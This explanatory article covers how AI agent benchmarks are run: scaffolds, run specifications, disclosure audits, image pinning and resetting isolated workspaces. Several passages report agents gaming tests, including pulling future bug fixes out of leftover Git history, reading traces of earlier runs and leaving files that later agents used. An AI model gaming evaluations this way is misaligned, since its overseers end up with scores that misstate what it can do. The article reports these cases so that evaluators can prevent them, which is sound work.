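# Isolated workspaces and common agent loops in the evaluation of AI agents

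## What an agent test consists of and why its conditions matter

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that lets the model act on a computer and see the results. The model only produces text. The program reads some of that text as instructions, such as to open a file or run a command, carries them out and returns the output. The model then picks its next step. Agents repair software, search the web and handle customer requests. To help people choose between agents, evaluators give them tasks with checkable results and count the successes. A benchmark is a fixed collection of such tasks, and an agent's score is the share it completes.

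Benchmarks for language models used to consist mostly of questions and answers, and many still do. GPQA-Diamond, a well-known example, has 198 multiple-choice science questions with four options each. The evaluator sends a question, gets back a letter and compares it with the answer key. According to Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks independently, the questions never change, so the evaluator chooses little more than the wording of the prompt and the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. When Epoch AI varied both on one open model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that was not statistically significant with so few questions.

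An agent test has far more conditions that can vary than a question-and-answer test. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 tasks, the agent receives the code of a real Python project and a bug report about it. It reads files, edits them and runs programs, often over many steps, and the evaluator then runs the project's tests on the resulting code. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) stresses that commands make lasting changes to files, packages and processes, and that the output of one command shapes the choice of the next. The computer is therefore part of the test, whereas it plays no role in the result of a question-and-answer benchmark. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* says that two agents with different time limits and hardware "aren't taking the same test".

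A question-and-answer benchmark may be cheaper to run than an agent test, but it can measure only part of the same ability. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, grant that such benchmarks can test things an agent needs, such as following instructions or knowing which tool suits a job. However, these benchmarks cannot show how a model handles the consequences of its own earlier actions, because each question is separate and unaffected by previous answers.

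### The parts, on one small task

Suppose a repository (a project's folder of code, with a record of past changes) contains a Python function for reading dates. The function reads "2026-03-07" correctly but crashes on "7 March 2026". Eleven of the repository's twelve tests pass and one fails. The agent is told to make the function accept both formats without breaking anything else.

A task consists of an instruction and a criterion for success. A run is one attempt at the task by one agent; some sources call it a trial, rollout or sample. The model is the language model under test. The scaffold is all the code and prompts around the model that make it an agent, including the agent loop, which is the repeated cycle of reasoning, action and result. The environment is everything the agent can read or change while it works: the repository, the installed programs, the network and any services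 it can contact. Evaluators usually prepare a separate workspace for each run, either a container (a walled-off set of files and processes on a shared machine) or a virtual machine (a simulated computer).

When the agent stops, a grader turns the result into a score. Here the grader is a script that runs the twelve tests and awards a success only if all of them pass. The score depends on the code, not on what the agent claims to have done. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has made a reservation. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Graders can also be wrong. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After fixes to the grading and the task descriptions, and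 a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, Anthropic recorded a score of 95%.

The evaluation harness is the software that sets up tasks, starts agents, records their actions and collects scores. Many writers also call the scaffold a harness. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, calls this usage "loose and polysemous" and traces it to the test harness of software engineering. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, treat scaffold and harness as near-synonyms but distinguish an evaluation harness, which wraps an agent, from an agent harness, which wraps a model. Some authors reserve "scaffold" for what exists before the run starts and "harness" for what executes it, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) rejects that split because real systems keep rebuilding their prompts and tool lists as they run. Readers of a published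 score have to work out from context which harness the writer means.

### Why a small difference can change the whole run

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, a framework for running several agent benchmarks under common conditions, write the course of a run as an equation:

E(t+1) = δ(E(t), a(t))

E(t) is the state of the environment after t actions, meaning every file, package, process and stored record. The agent's next action is a(t). The transition function δ gives the next state, E(t+1), from E(t) and a(t). A run begins at E(0) and ends after T actions at E(T), which the evaluator keeps for grading.

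After two steps, the state is E(2) = δ(δ(E(0), a(0)), a(1)). The starting state, E(0), remains the innermost term however many steps follow.

On the date task, suppose the agent first runs the tests and then tries to install a library that can read "7 March 2026". In one workspace the installation works and the repair takes two lines. Now change E(0), so that an old version of the library is already present. The same command finds the library in place and does nothing, and the two-line repair calls a function that the old version lacks. Or leave the files alone and change δ, by blocking downloads. The same action in the same repository now produces an error message. (One could equally count the block as part of the starting state. The bookkeeping matters less than the fact that the result differs.)

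So far the actions have stayed the same, but in a real run they would change. *AgentMercury* (2026) explains that the agent never sees the state itself, only an observation of it, such as the printed output of a command, and that it chooses each action from the history of observations so far. An agent that reads "download failed" will probably write its own date parser. It may do that well, or it may break one of the eleven tests that used to pass. The scaffold also affects the agent's choices, since it controls how much of the output reaches the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed loop in which the model has access only to the part of the state that the scaffold exposes. If the scaffold trims a long error message and the useful line was at the end, the model has to work without it.

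The equation assumes an idealised environment that changes only when the agent acts and always responds in the same way. Under those assumptions, the same starting state and the same actions give the same run. *AgentMercury* offers this kind of reproducibility, which applies to replaying a recorded list of actions but not to asking the model to attempt the task again. Live websites and slow services break the assumptions.

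### How two attempts by the same model can differ

Suppose one model attempts the date task twice, succeeding once and failing once. There are a lot of candidate explanations:

- The model chose different words. Sampling involves chance, and Zhu, Sun and colleagues add that identical model weights can give different outputs under different serving software.
- The company serving the model cut a reply short or refused a request because of heavy traffic. Epoch AI found both faults among commercial providers of open models, and considers the choice of provider the largest source of variation in results.
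- The scaffolds differed. One told the model to run all the tests before finishing; the other did not. Or one repaired a slightly malformed command that the other rejected, or dropped the bug report from the model's view once the history grew long.
- The workspaces had different versions of Python, a different time zone, or different leftover files.
- Only one run could reach the internet, or had permission to install packages.
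- One run hit a limit on time, steps or memory just before saving the edit.
- The machinery broke. Such infrastructure failures can remove tasks altogether: Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested two of its models, o3 and o4-mini.
- Somebody had changed the tests in between.

Repeating the test deals with only some of this, because the list mixes random variation with differing conditions and, in the case of leftover files, possible state contamination.

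Random variation is the variation that remains when the evaluator has fixed every condition that can be fixed. In the equation, E(0) and δ stay the same but the actions differ. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured it by running three models with two scaffolds, at two temperature settings each, through SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. Scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten passes with identical settings. One model, Qwen3-32B, ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory removes chance from the choice of words, did not help, and the same model then ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. The runs typically diverged within the first few percent of their text, and small early differences grew into different solution strategies. Some of the randomness comes from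 serving software and the timing of tools rather than from the model. Averaging over several passes reduces its effect. If single passes have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the mean of ten independent passes has a standard deviation of about 0.5.

Repeating a test does not remove the effect of a consistent difference in conditions. If one model always has internet access on the date task and the other never does, a thousand runs each will measure the gap between their scores precisely, but that gap will still include any effect of internet access. The evaluator has to either match the conditions or report the difference as part of what the test compares.

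State contamination occurs when something one run did or left behind changes another run's starting conditions or outcome. (In writing about benchmarks, "contamination" more often means that test answers appeared in a model's training data, which is a separate problem.) Suppose the agent repairs the date parser in the first run and records the change in the repository's history. If the evaluator restores the files but forgets the history, the agent in the second run can read the log, find the repair and copy it. Anthropic saw this in its internal tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by examining the history left by previous runs. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) cites a case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, in which an agent left behind instructions and files that agents in later runs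 found and used. Adding more runs doesn't fix the problem and may make it worse, because the agent in each new run has more to find.

Runs can also fail together without affecting one another. If every machine has too little memory, ten attempts at the date task may all crash, and Anthropic rightly warns that those ten failures are not independent evidence about the agent. Cleaning the workspace between runs would not help, because nothing has passed from one run to the next. Casheekar and Tangirala likewise consider runs separate when no run can alter another's relevant starting conditions or outcome, even if a common cause makes their results similar. They also allow for tests that deliberately carry things over between runs, for instance when an agent is supposed to learn from earlier jobs. In such tests, the connected series counts as one observation.

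### When the leaders are a few points apart

These conditions matter most when agents' scores are close, as those of leading models usually are. On SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of software repairs, Zhang and colleagues report that six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% when all used the same scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, and its score rose to 55.4% when the scaffold was Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. That 9.5-point gain is about twice the 4.9-point gap between first and sixth place.

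Six models picked from the top of a leaderboard are bound to have similar scores, and the 9.5-point rise comes from one model and two scaffolds, one of them built by the model's own developer. The comparison shows that a scaffold can affect scores more than the choice among leading models does, but not that scaffolds matter more than models in general. Zhang and colleagues limit their own thesis to long tasks and models of comparable strength.

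The effect of the rest of the environment is less settled. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold shifts SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for one model and 15 for another, but thinks the execution environment usually has little effect unless it is broken or lets agents cheat. Anthropic measured a 6-point gap on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark between its tightest and loosest hardware limits. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the 6-point gap is between extremes and ordinary settings differ by less. Even so, Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead below 3 points until the configurations are documented and matched.

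Chance alone would justify some of that caution. If the score from a single pass through a benchmark has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two agents' single-pass scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2). Chance could therefore easily produce a two-point lead, even without differences in hardware or scaffolds. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invites comments on a draft guide, the US standards agency NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

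## Deciding what the score should describe and writing the run specification

An evaluator has to decide what a score should describe before deciding which conditions to fix. Zhu, Sun and colleagues give the example of two models that score 62 and 58 on the same agent benchmark. If both ran in the same scaffold, the gap is evidence about the models. If each ran in an agent that its developer had tuned separately, the gap is between two products, and the higher-scoring product may contain the weaker model. If the evaluator deliberately varied the conditions for a single model or product, the scores show how robust it is. Any of these results can be published as "LLM agent performance".

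Zhu, Sun and colleagues divide the choice into two decisions. The candidate boundary defines what the evaluator is comparing and which parts belong to it. For everything outside that boundary, the condition policy specifies whether the evaluator keeps it fixed, matches it across candidates, or varies it over a list written in advance. A systematic difference that is neither part of the candidate nor on the list is a confound, meaning it could explain the gap in scores just as well as the candidate does.

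| | Model claim | Product claim | Robustness claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which model does better inside this agent? | Which complete agent does better under these rules? | How much does one candidate's score move when conditions change? |
| Model | Differs | Each product's own | Same throughout |
| Prompts, planning, memory, handling of tool calls | Same or matched | Each product's own | Same if the candidate is a product; may vary if it is a model |
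| Workspace, network, limits | Same or matched | Common rules for all | Vary according to the list |
| Tasks and grader | Same | Same | Normally the same |

The entry on prompts is the easiest to get wrong. An evaluator can test how robust a model is by rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of every run). But this doesn't work for testing the robustness of a product that includes its prompt, because rewriting the prompt changes the product itself.

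The useful claim depends on who will use the score. On the date-parser task, a team choosing a model for its own coding agent needs a model claim, preferably from tests inside that agent. A company buying a finished coding assistant needs a product claim, and has little reason to care whether the model or the scaffold accounts for the performance. A company that already has an assistant and plans to move to a newer version of Python needs a robustness claim.

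Claims about models are the hardest to support, because the evaluator often cannot give two models identical input. Zhu, Sun and colleagues point out that OpenAI's strict mode for tool calls makes developers mark every parameter as required and let optional ones take an empty value, while Google's Gemini accepts only part of the usual notation for describing tools. The evaluator therefore has to write two descriptions of the same tool, check that they mean the same thing and publish the translation rules. Some hosting services also refuse requests through a content filter that sits outside the model. The evaluator can learn little from such a refusal about whether the model could have done the task, but it counts as a failure unless the evaluator logs it separately.

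The choice of shared scaffold also determines which ability the test measures. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) reports that the same model produced only plans under a weak scaffold but valid data-selection procedures under a strong one. An open instruction tests whether the agent can discover a method, while a detailed scaffold tests whether it can carry out and adapt a method it was given. A commercial agent designed around one model is a doubtful shared scaffold, because other models' scores may reflect how well they fit it.

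### How UniACE separates the parts

The UniACE framework, whose equation for a run appeared earlier, is a worked example of a test designed for model claims. Zhu, Li and colleagues describe every benchmark as a triplet:

D = ⟨I, T, E⟩

I is the set of instructions. Each entry holds a task's text, its reference answer and any extra information needed to run the task. The agent never sees the reference answer. T is the set of tools, each a Python function with stated inputs and outputs. E is the set of environments, which consists of the files, databases and services that the framework copies separately for each task. For the date task, the request to accept both formats and the criterion that all twelve tests pass would go in I, a shell and a file editor would go in T, and the repository would go in E.

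An experiment then has its own description:

C = (C_sys, C_agent)

The system settings, C_sys, specify the benchmark, the model, the software or company serving it, the sampling settings and the evaluation method. The agent settings, C_agent, specify the agent's name, description, permitted tools and, optionally, its own system prompt. When several agents work together, C_agent also determines which one acts next. To test another model, an evaluator changes only C_sys.

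Most benchmarks package their tasks with a prompt, a memory format, a retry policy and a stopping rule. Separating the tasks from these components lets an evaluator see what changes when a benchmark moves to a different scaffold. The changes can be large, and in UniACE some scores rose while others fell compared with those from the original packages. The separation also lets an evaluator replace the live web with saved pages while keeping the same agent.

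The framework cannot make the common scaffold neutral, and Zhu, Li and colleagues do not claim that it does. On one web-search task, its system prompt ran to about 120 lines and included a worked example of a multi-step search, which could help some models more than others. In the main experiments, every agent had at most 20 steps. Hitting that cap accounted for 32.4% of the failure labels for GPT-5-mini, so its scores partly reflect how well it works within that limit. UniACE also keeps each benchmark's success criteria, but where those criteria call for a judging model, the team used Gemini-3-Flash, which was also being tested. These settings are all defensible, but a different evaluator could have chosen others.

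### A filled-in specification for the date task

A run specification turns the chosen claim into a list of conditions. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) provides a template that a program can fill in after each run. The table below follows its general layout and adds fields that the template lacks for the network policy, hardware, reset method and rule for infrastructure failures. The names and values are invented.

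| Condition | Value |
|---|---|
| Claim | Which of two models repairs the date function more often inside this scaffold |
| Models | model-a-2026-09-15 and model-b-2026-10-02, each served by its own developer |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0; at most 4,096 tokens (word fragments) per reply; no fixed random seed available |
| Scaffold | example-agent 1.4.2, commit 7c1e0b9, with the full system prompt attached |
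| Image | sha256:9f2c…e71a; Python 3.12.4, UTC time zone, US English language settings |
| Tools | Shell, file editor, submit |
| Network policy | The workspace can reach no outside address; the scaffold contacts the model from outside the workspace |
| Memory and processor | 2 GB guaranteed, hard limit of 4 GB; two processor cores |
| Time | 20 minutes per run; 120 seconds per command |
| Steps and tokens | 50 steps; 400,000 tokens, counting input and output |
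| Reset | A new container from the image for every run; the repository's history holds one commit |
| Grader | Version 1.1, commit b20d4f6; restores the twelve original tests after the agent stops and requires all to pass |
| Runs | 20 per model, in alternating order, on 1 and 2 December 2026; the score is the share of successes |
| Infrastructure failures | Repeat the run if the container does not start, the machine crashes or the model's service still returns errors after three retries; publish the number of repeats |
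| Agent failures | Wrong result, or reaching the limit on time, steps, tokens or memory |
| Records | Every action and output, final files, tokens, time and cost |

The image is the saved template from which the evaluator starts each container. The long code beginning with "sha256" is the image's digest, a fingerprint calculated from its contents that changes whenever they do. Many projects instead publish a tag, such as "latest", which a maintainer can later attach to a different image. The specification includes the run dates because companies sometimes redirect a model's public name to a newer version without announcing it. The language settings matter for this task because Python's standard date functions can take the names of months from them.

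The rule for failures involves judgement. Another evaluator might reasonably repeat a run that exhausts its memory, arguing that 4 GB was too little for the job. Either rule can work if the evaluator chooses it beforehand. An evaluator who decides after seeing the results can unintentionally excuse one model's crashes and count the other's.

To support a product claim, the evaluator would replace the two models with two named versions of complete agents, each with its own prompts, tools and sampling settings. The image, network policy, limits, grader and number of runs would stay the same. To support a robustness claim, the evaluator would test one candidate on, say, three images with different versions of Python, all listed before the first run, and report the lowest and highest scores.

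If model B's service fails on the first evening and its last six runs take place two days late, the published record should include both the plan and what happened. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, has an entry where the evaluator explains any difference between the planned resources and the actual run. If the grader changes between two rounds of testing, Zhu, Sun and colleagues recommend running a few of the same candidates under both versions. If the candidates' scores shift by about the same amount and their ranking stays the same, the evaluator can present the two rounds as one linked series. Otherwise, the results belong in separate tables.

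### What published evaluations disclose

Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after trying to compare two published SWE-bench Verified scores that were about ten points apart for nominally the same model. They spent an afternoon going through both reports and the benchmark's code and still could not tell which score to cite. The reports had used different scaffolds, and the benchmark's maintainers had since relabeled the official one.

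The researchers then scored how much twelve well-known benchmark papers and their public code disclosed about how the evaluations were run. Eight of the papers covered agents, and four covered static tests, in which the model just gives an answer. Each paper received 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none on each of five fields.

| Field | Mean, eight agent papers | Mean, four static papers |
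|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model and sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers identified its environment by digest, and none reported the tokens, money or time its runs used. Only two of all twelve papers fully disclosed their model and sampling settings. AgentBench had the highest overall score among the agent papers, at 0.70, while SWE-bench and GAIA had the lowest, at 0.20. The audit found omissions but no false statements.

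The agent papers' average is lower because of their scores on cost, benchmark versions and failure counts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the scaffold field, which does not apply to static tests, pulls the average down, but in their own figures the agent papers did better on that field than they did overall. Without it, the agent papers' mean would fall slightly, to 0.36.

The audit is a small pilot, so its exact averages deserve little weight. One person scored each paper once, using only the abstract and code repository for OSWorld and MLE-bench. AgentBench received full marks for its sampling settings despite giving no run date, and a stricter reader would have marked it down. The sample consists of papers that introduced benchmarks, some before today's scaffolds existed, so it cannot show how well a typical 2026 results paper reports its runs. The finding that no paper gave an image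 digest is more reliable because it required almost no judgement.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) read 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, published by developers and outside testers between 2023 and 2025, and found similar gaps. Seven specified the access or resources available to the testers, such as computing power and time, but all seven gave minimal detail. Three gave details of how the organisation had selected its evaluators, or of contracts and conflicts of interest. None stated when its findings would go out of date, for example after further training of the model.

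### Proposals for fuller disclosure

The most detailed proposal for agents is the Harness Card of Zhang and colleagues, which has seven parts:

- Execution covers the sandbox, access to files and the network, and limits on time and steps.
- Tools covers the list of tools, their descriptions and the form of error messages.
- Context covers how much history the model sees and how the scaffold shortens or retrieves it.
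- Scheduling covers the agent loop, retries and the rule for stopping.
- Observability covers the logs and saved states.
- Verification covers the checks that the scaffold makes on the model's output.
- Governance covers permissions, the handling of passwords and other secrets, and points where a human must approve an action.

Zhang and colleagues filled in such a card for their own experiment with three scaffolds, and the full version has 25 rows. One scaffold allowed about 200,000 tokens of history and kept every earlier step, while the other two allowed 32,000 and summarised older steps. Readers could not learn this from the scores alone. But the table describes the runtime as a Docker pipeline (Docker is a widely used container program) without giving an image digest.

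Audit Cards are broader and less technical. Staufer and colleagues propose that evaluators report who they are, what they evaluated and whether that included the scaffold, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the organisation chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout. Unlike a list of software versions, this information helps a reader judge whether to trust the evaluator. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) has a shorter list that separates attempted tasks from technically completed ones, and both from outcomes that complied with policy or were verified externally, which matters for agents with real permissions.

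Official guidance has been slower to cover agents. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document in July that excludes agent evaluations. The network says that many of the document's practices carry over to agents, but it names scaffold design, sandbox configuration and agent reliability as extra problems and refers readers to other sources, including the NIST draft. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network's members discussed the difficulties of evaluating agents when they met in Seoul.

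Long forms have practical drawbacks. Staufer and colleagues concede that reporting takes time that evaluators often lack, and that a reader may be unable to verify what an evaluator has written. Automatic recording can save some of that time. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote additions of about 30 lines for two existing agent programs so that each run saves its own record. Software can log a digest or a step limit with almost no extra work, but it cannot explain why the evaluator chose a limit of 50 steps.

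Full disclosure also does not make two scores comparable. Even if two reports describe their different scaffolds perfectly, a reader cannot tell how much of the gap between the scores, if any, comes from the scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues therefore want model comparisons either to use the same scaffold for every model or to test several models with several scaffolds, starting with two of each.

### Whether fixed conditions are too artificial

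A common objection is that nobody works under such conditions. A programmer given the date task would probably look online for a library and install it, which the specification above forbids. Real workspaces also contain half-finished changes, outdated packages and colleagues who can answer questions. A model might therefore do better or worse in an office than in a sealed container.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues reply that a fair comparison requires matched conditions, which need not be sealed or simple. The WebArena benchmark runs working copies of websites on the evaluator's own machines, so agents use realistic pages that the evaluator can restore. Product comparisons can use the live internet if all candidates have the same kinds of task, access rules, grader and budget. In each case, the evaluator should state the conditions in the published claim. For example, the evaluator could write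 "Under this specification, model A repaired the function in 14 of 20 runs and model B in 11", but these runs would not justify the broader claim that "Model A is better at repairing code".

This reply answers the charge that controlled tests mislead, as long as people repeat the whole sentence and not just the ranking. It is less useful to a buyer whose programmers all have internet access, because a carefully limited claim can be true and still not help that buyer. Zhu, Sun and colleagues accept that controlled and live tests provide different evidence and cannot replace each other, and that no finite list of varied conditions can establish robustness everywhere. For the date task, the evaluator could repeat all 40 runs with downloads allowed. If model A leads without the internet and model B leads with it, the evaluator should publish both results, since an average would describe neither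 situation.

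## Giving every run the same fresh workspace

The reset line in the date task's specification calls for a new container from the image for every run. Following that one line takes a fairly long procedure. The evaluator builds and pins the image, removes anything that gives away the answer, and confirms that the task is solvable. Each run then gets a private copy of the workspace, which the evaluator grades and then destroys. If the agent could change anything outside that copy, the evaluator has to restore that too. Nearly all of this work concerns E(0), the starting state in the UniACE equation.

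### Building and pinning the image

Docker builds an image from a recipe, a short text file of instructions. For the date task, the recipe would name a base system with Python 3.12.4, copy in the repository and install the packages the tests need. The same recipe can produce two different images if it is built twice. A build in September may pick up newer packages than a build in March, and the base system's maintainers may have moved its tag to a new version in between. It is safer to build once, store the finished image and start every run from its digest.

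A Docker image's digest covers the whole image. Each layer of files has a SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit number computed from its contents. A short document called the manifest lists those hashes, and the digest is the hash of the manifest. Some digests, however, identify an index of separate images for different types of processor. Two colleagues who request the same digest, one on an Intel server and one on a recent Apple laptop, can then receive different programs, so the specification should also name the processor type.

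The digest fixes only what is already in the image. Anything downloaded during the run needs a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package and its dependencies. Without one, a requirement such as "version 2.8 or later" can install a different date parser next month. Downloads can be hard to eliminate. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired edition of the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, cut agents off from the internet but reopened the network for grading, because 32 tasks download material at that stage and so still depend on outside servers.

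Pinned images also go out of date. When Dan and colleagues compared three scaffolds, two would not install on some images. Older Alpine Linux images lacked a recent version of a standard C++ library, and Debian 11 images pointed to package sources that Debian no longer maintained. The team added the missing system packages, then ran all nine combinations of model and scaffold on the same patched images. If they had patched images only for the scaffolds that needed it, the scaffolds would have run in different environments.

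Every run also needs the same clock setting and random seeds. If one of the twelve tests supplies "7 March" with no year and expects the answer to be in 2026, it will start failing in January 2027. A container takes the date from its host machine, so to set the date the evaluator needs either a library that intercepts programs' requests for the time or a virtual machine, which has its own clock. A false date can break encrypted connections, because they fail if a website's certificate appears to have expired or not to be valid yet.

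A seed is the number from which a program generates a random sequence. Unless the evaluator fixes a seed, Python goes through a set of strings in a different order each time it starts, so a badly written test can pass in one run and fail in another. Fixing seeds in the workspace does not remove the model's own randomness, which Bjarnason and colleagues found persists even at temperature 0.

The evaluator then loads the files and data for the task. For the date function, that means one repository. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing the security of agents, supplies inboxes, web pages, virtual financial accounts and stores of remembered information. In some of its tasks, the agent's memory already contains a malicious rule, or a plugin is already compromised, to test what the agent does next. A fresh workspace is one in its defined starting state, which can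 include faults the evaluator put there on purpose.

### Removing the answer

In benchmarks built from real bugs, somebody has already fixed each bug. To make a task, the builder usually copies a project's whole current repository and then uses Git, the program that records its history, to return the files to their state just before the fix. But the hidden ".git" folder still holds every later commit (a recorded set of changes), including the fix. An agent can use ordinary Git commands to list the later commits, print the right one and apply it.

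Some agents search a repository's history for the future fix and extract it. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding editor. A model read the records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, without seeing whether each run had passed, and concluded that the agent had done this in 9% of them. That figure depends on the auditing model's judgement, but the recorded commands are strong evidence. In one run, Cursor's own model printed a commit by its identifier and then used Git to apply it.

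Evaluators can strip the Git history completely or in part. Before the agent starts, Cursor deletes the ".git" folder and creates a new repository with a single commit. It restores the original history only for scoring. This method is simple and hard to get wrong, but it removes old commits that a programmer might consult to learn why a line of code exists.

The alternative, which takes more care, is to keep the earlier history and remove only the commits made after the task's starting point. Deleting the branches and tags that lead to a later commit makes it harder to find, but the commit stays in the folder until Git's cleanup process discards it. After the cleanup, the evaluator should check that Git can no longer retrieve the fix by its identifier.

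SWE-bench's maintainers removed the future commits from their images after a user publicly reported the loophole in 2025, and did further cleaning in early 2026. Jain's team had downloaded its images before the fix. SWE-bench Pro had the same leak, which users reported in 2025 and again in 2026, and Dan and colleagues removed the history from its images for the second edition. A score on either benchmark therefore needs to be reported with an image digest, or at least a date, because images downloaded before the fixes still contain the leak. The leak also affects scores, as several models did worse once Cursor had blocked access to both the history and the open web.

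Removing the history does not remove every sign that a fix exists. One task in SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of the benchmark that covers several programming languages, comes from a 2019 bug report about jq, a small program for extracting data from text files. The agent first tried to reproduce the bug, but it used the copy of jq installed with the operating system. The image was built after the bug was fixed, so that copy worked correctly. The agent inferred that somebody had already solved the problem, and Jain reports that this pushed it towards searching for the fix instead of working one out.

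The agent couldn't copy code from the installed program, but seeing it work gave the agent a reason to look for code elsewhere. To prevent this, the evaluator can install system packages that predate the fix, or remove the system's copy of the program if nothing else needs it. A simple check is to run the example from the bug report with every copy of the program in the image. Jain gives only this case, but the same thing could easily happen on the date task. If the image contained a newer release of the project alongside the old code, the agent could type "7 March 2026" into the newer copy and find that it worked.

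Ordinary files in the workspace can also contain answers. In their first round of repairs, Dan and colleagues fixed 40 SWE-bench Pro images, some of which contained leaked tests or fixtures (the sample data that tests read).

### Confirming that the task is solvable

Before any model starts, the evaluator should run the grader on a reference solution and on the untouched repository. If the reference solution fails, the task may be impossible, and if the untouched repository passes, an agent can succeed by doing nothing. On the date task, the reference solution should pass all twelve tests and the untouched repository only eleven.

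Dan and colleagues ran both checks on all 642 tasks in their final set, and every task met both conditions. Before reaching that result, they found problems in several tasks. In one, the correct solution failed because a fixture had lost its Windows-style line endings. In another, the image lacked SoftHSM, a program that imitates a hardware security device, so the test that needed it was skipped and the grader counted it as a failure. They discarded that task and two others whose images prevented proper grading.

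These checks are necessary but fairly weak. A reference solution is a finished set of edits, and applying it doesn't require reading the instruction, installing packages or looking anything up. It can therefore pass when the instruction names the wrong file or the package server is out of reach. Dan and colleagues therefore tested each instruction they edited by asking a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, to write a repair from the text alone. They kept the edit only if that repair passed the hidden tests.

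Trial runs by capable agents reveal other faults, some of which appear only when an agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it. Dan and colleagues ran four combinations of model and scaffold on every task, then had a model read each failed run and decide whether the agent or the task was to blame. This flagged 39 tasks that a separate audit of the instructions, tests and reference solutions had missed.

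### Starting a private copy and resetting it

For a repair task, the private copy is usually a container. SWE-bench provides a prepared image for each task. The image's layers are read-only, and each container started from it adds a thin layer that records only that container's changes. Twenty runs can therefore share one stored image while their edits stay separate. Deleting a container also deletes its layer.

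Deleting a container doesn't undo changes the agent made outside it. If the evaluator connected a folder on the host so that runs could share downloaded packages, that folder remains, along with whatever the agent put in it. Containers also share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system.

OSWorld tests agents on desktop work, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting, so it needs a whole computer. Before each task, its harness restores a virtual machine from a snapshot, then runs a setup script that downloads the task's files and opens the right programs. A snapshot that includes memory can restore running programs and open windows, which a new container cannot. It also restores the clock time and login sessions from when the evaluator saved it. If those sessions have since expired on the server, every run starts at a login page.

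WebArena's copied websites include a shop, a discussion forum and a code-hosting site. Each site comes as a container image, so the evaluator resets it by deleting the container and starting a new one. The instructions call for a reset after all 812 tasks have been run. Resetting a large site after every task would take far longer, but without those resets a comment or an order from one task can remain during a later one. Evaluators who want strictly separate runs have to reset more often or give each agent its own set of sites.

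τ-bench has a lighter method because its world is much smaller. The agent plays a customer-service employee for a shop or an airline, and the state consists of a modest collection of records. The harness reloads these from files before each conversation. To grade the result, it loads another clean copy, applies the correct actions to it and compares the two sets of records. The simulated customer is itself a language model, however, so identical records do not guarantee an identical conversation.

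WorkArena's tasks take place on ServiceNow, a commercial cloud platform for office work, so an evaluator cannot take a snapshot of the servers. Instead, the harness creates a temporary user and the records that the task needs, and deletes them afterwards. This gives each run a namespace, a separate area within one shared service. If the harness crashes before the cleanup, the temporary user and records remain on the platform.

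| Means of isolation | What a reset restores | What stays shared | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Files and processes inside the container | The host's kernel, clock and hardware; connected folders; outside services | Usually seconds to start, and little disk space per run |
| Virtual machine with snapshot | The whole simulated computer, including running programs if the snapshot covers memory | Physical hardware and outside services | Often a minute or so to restore, and gigabytes of memory and disk per run |
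| Reseeded database | Stored records | The program that serves the records, its temporary data, and any messages it has already sent | Almost nothing for a small set of files; many minutes for a large site |
| Separate namespace in a shared service | Only the account and records created for the run, provided that the cleanup works | Everything else in the service, including its software version, settings and traffic | Cheap to create, but laborious to program and check |

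The evaluator can decide which of these to use by listing everything the agent can change. On the date task, a container covers the whole list. An agent that repairs a booking website and then tries it out needs a container for the code and a reseeded database for the bookings. If the agent can also send email, it needs a mail server that the evaluator can reset, because real messages can't be recalled.

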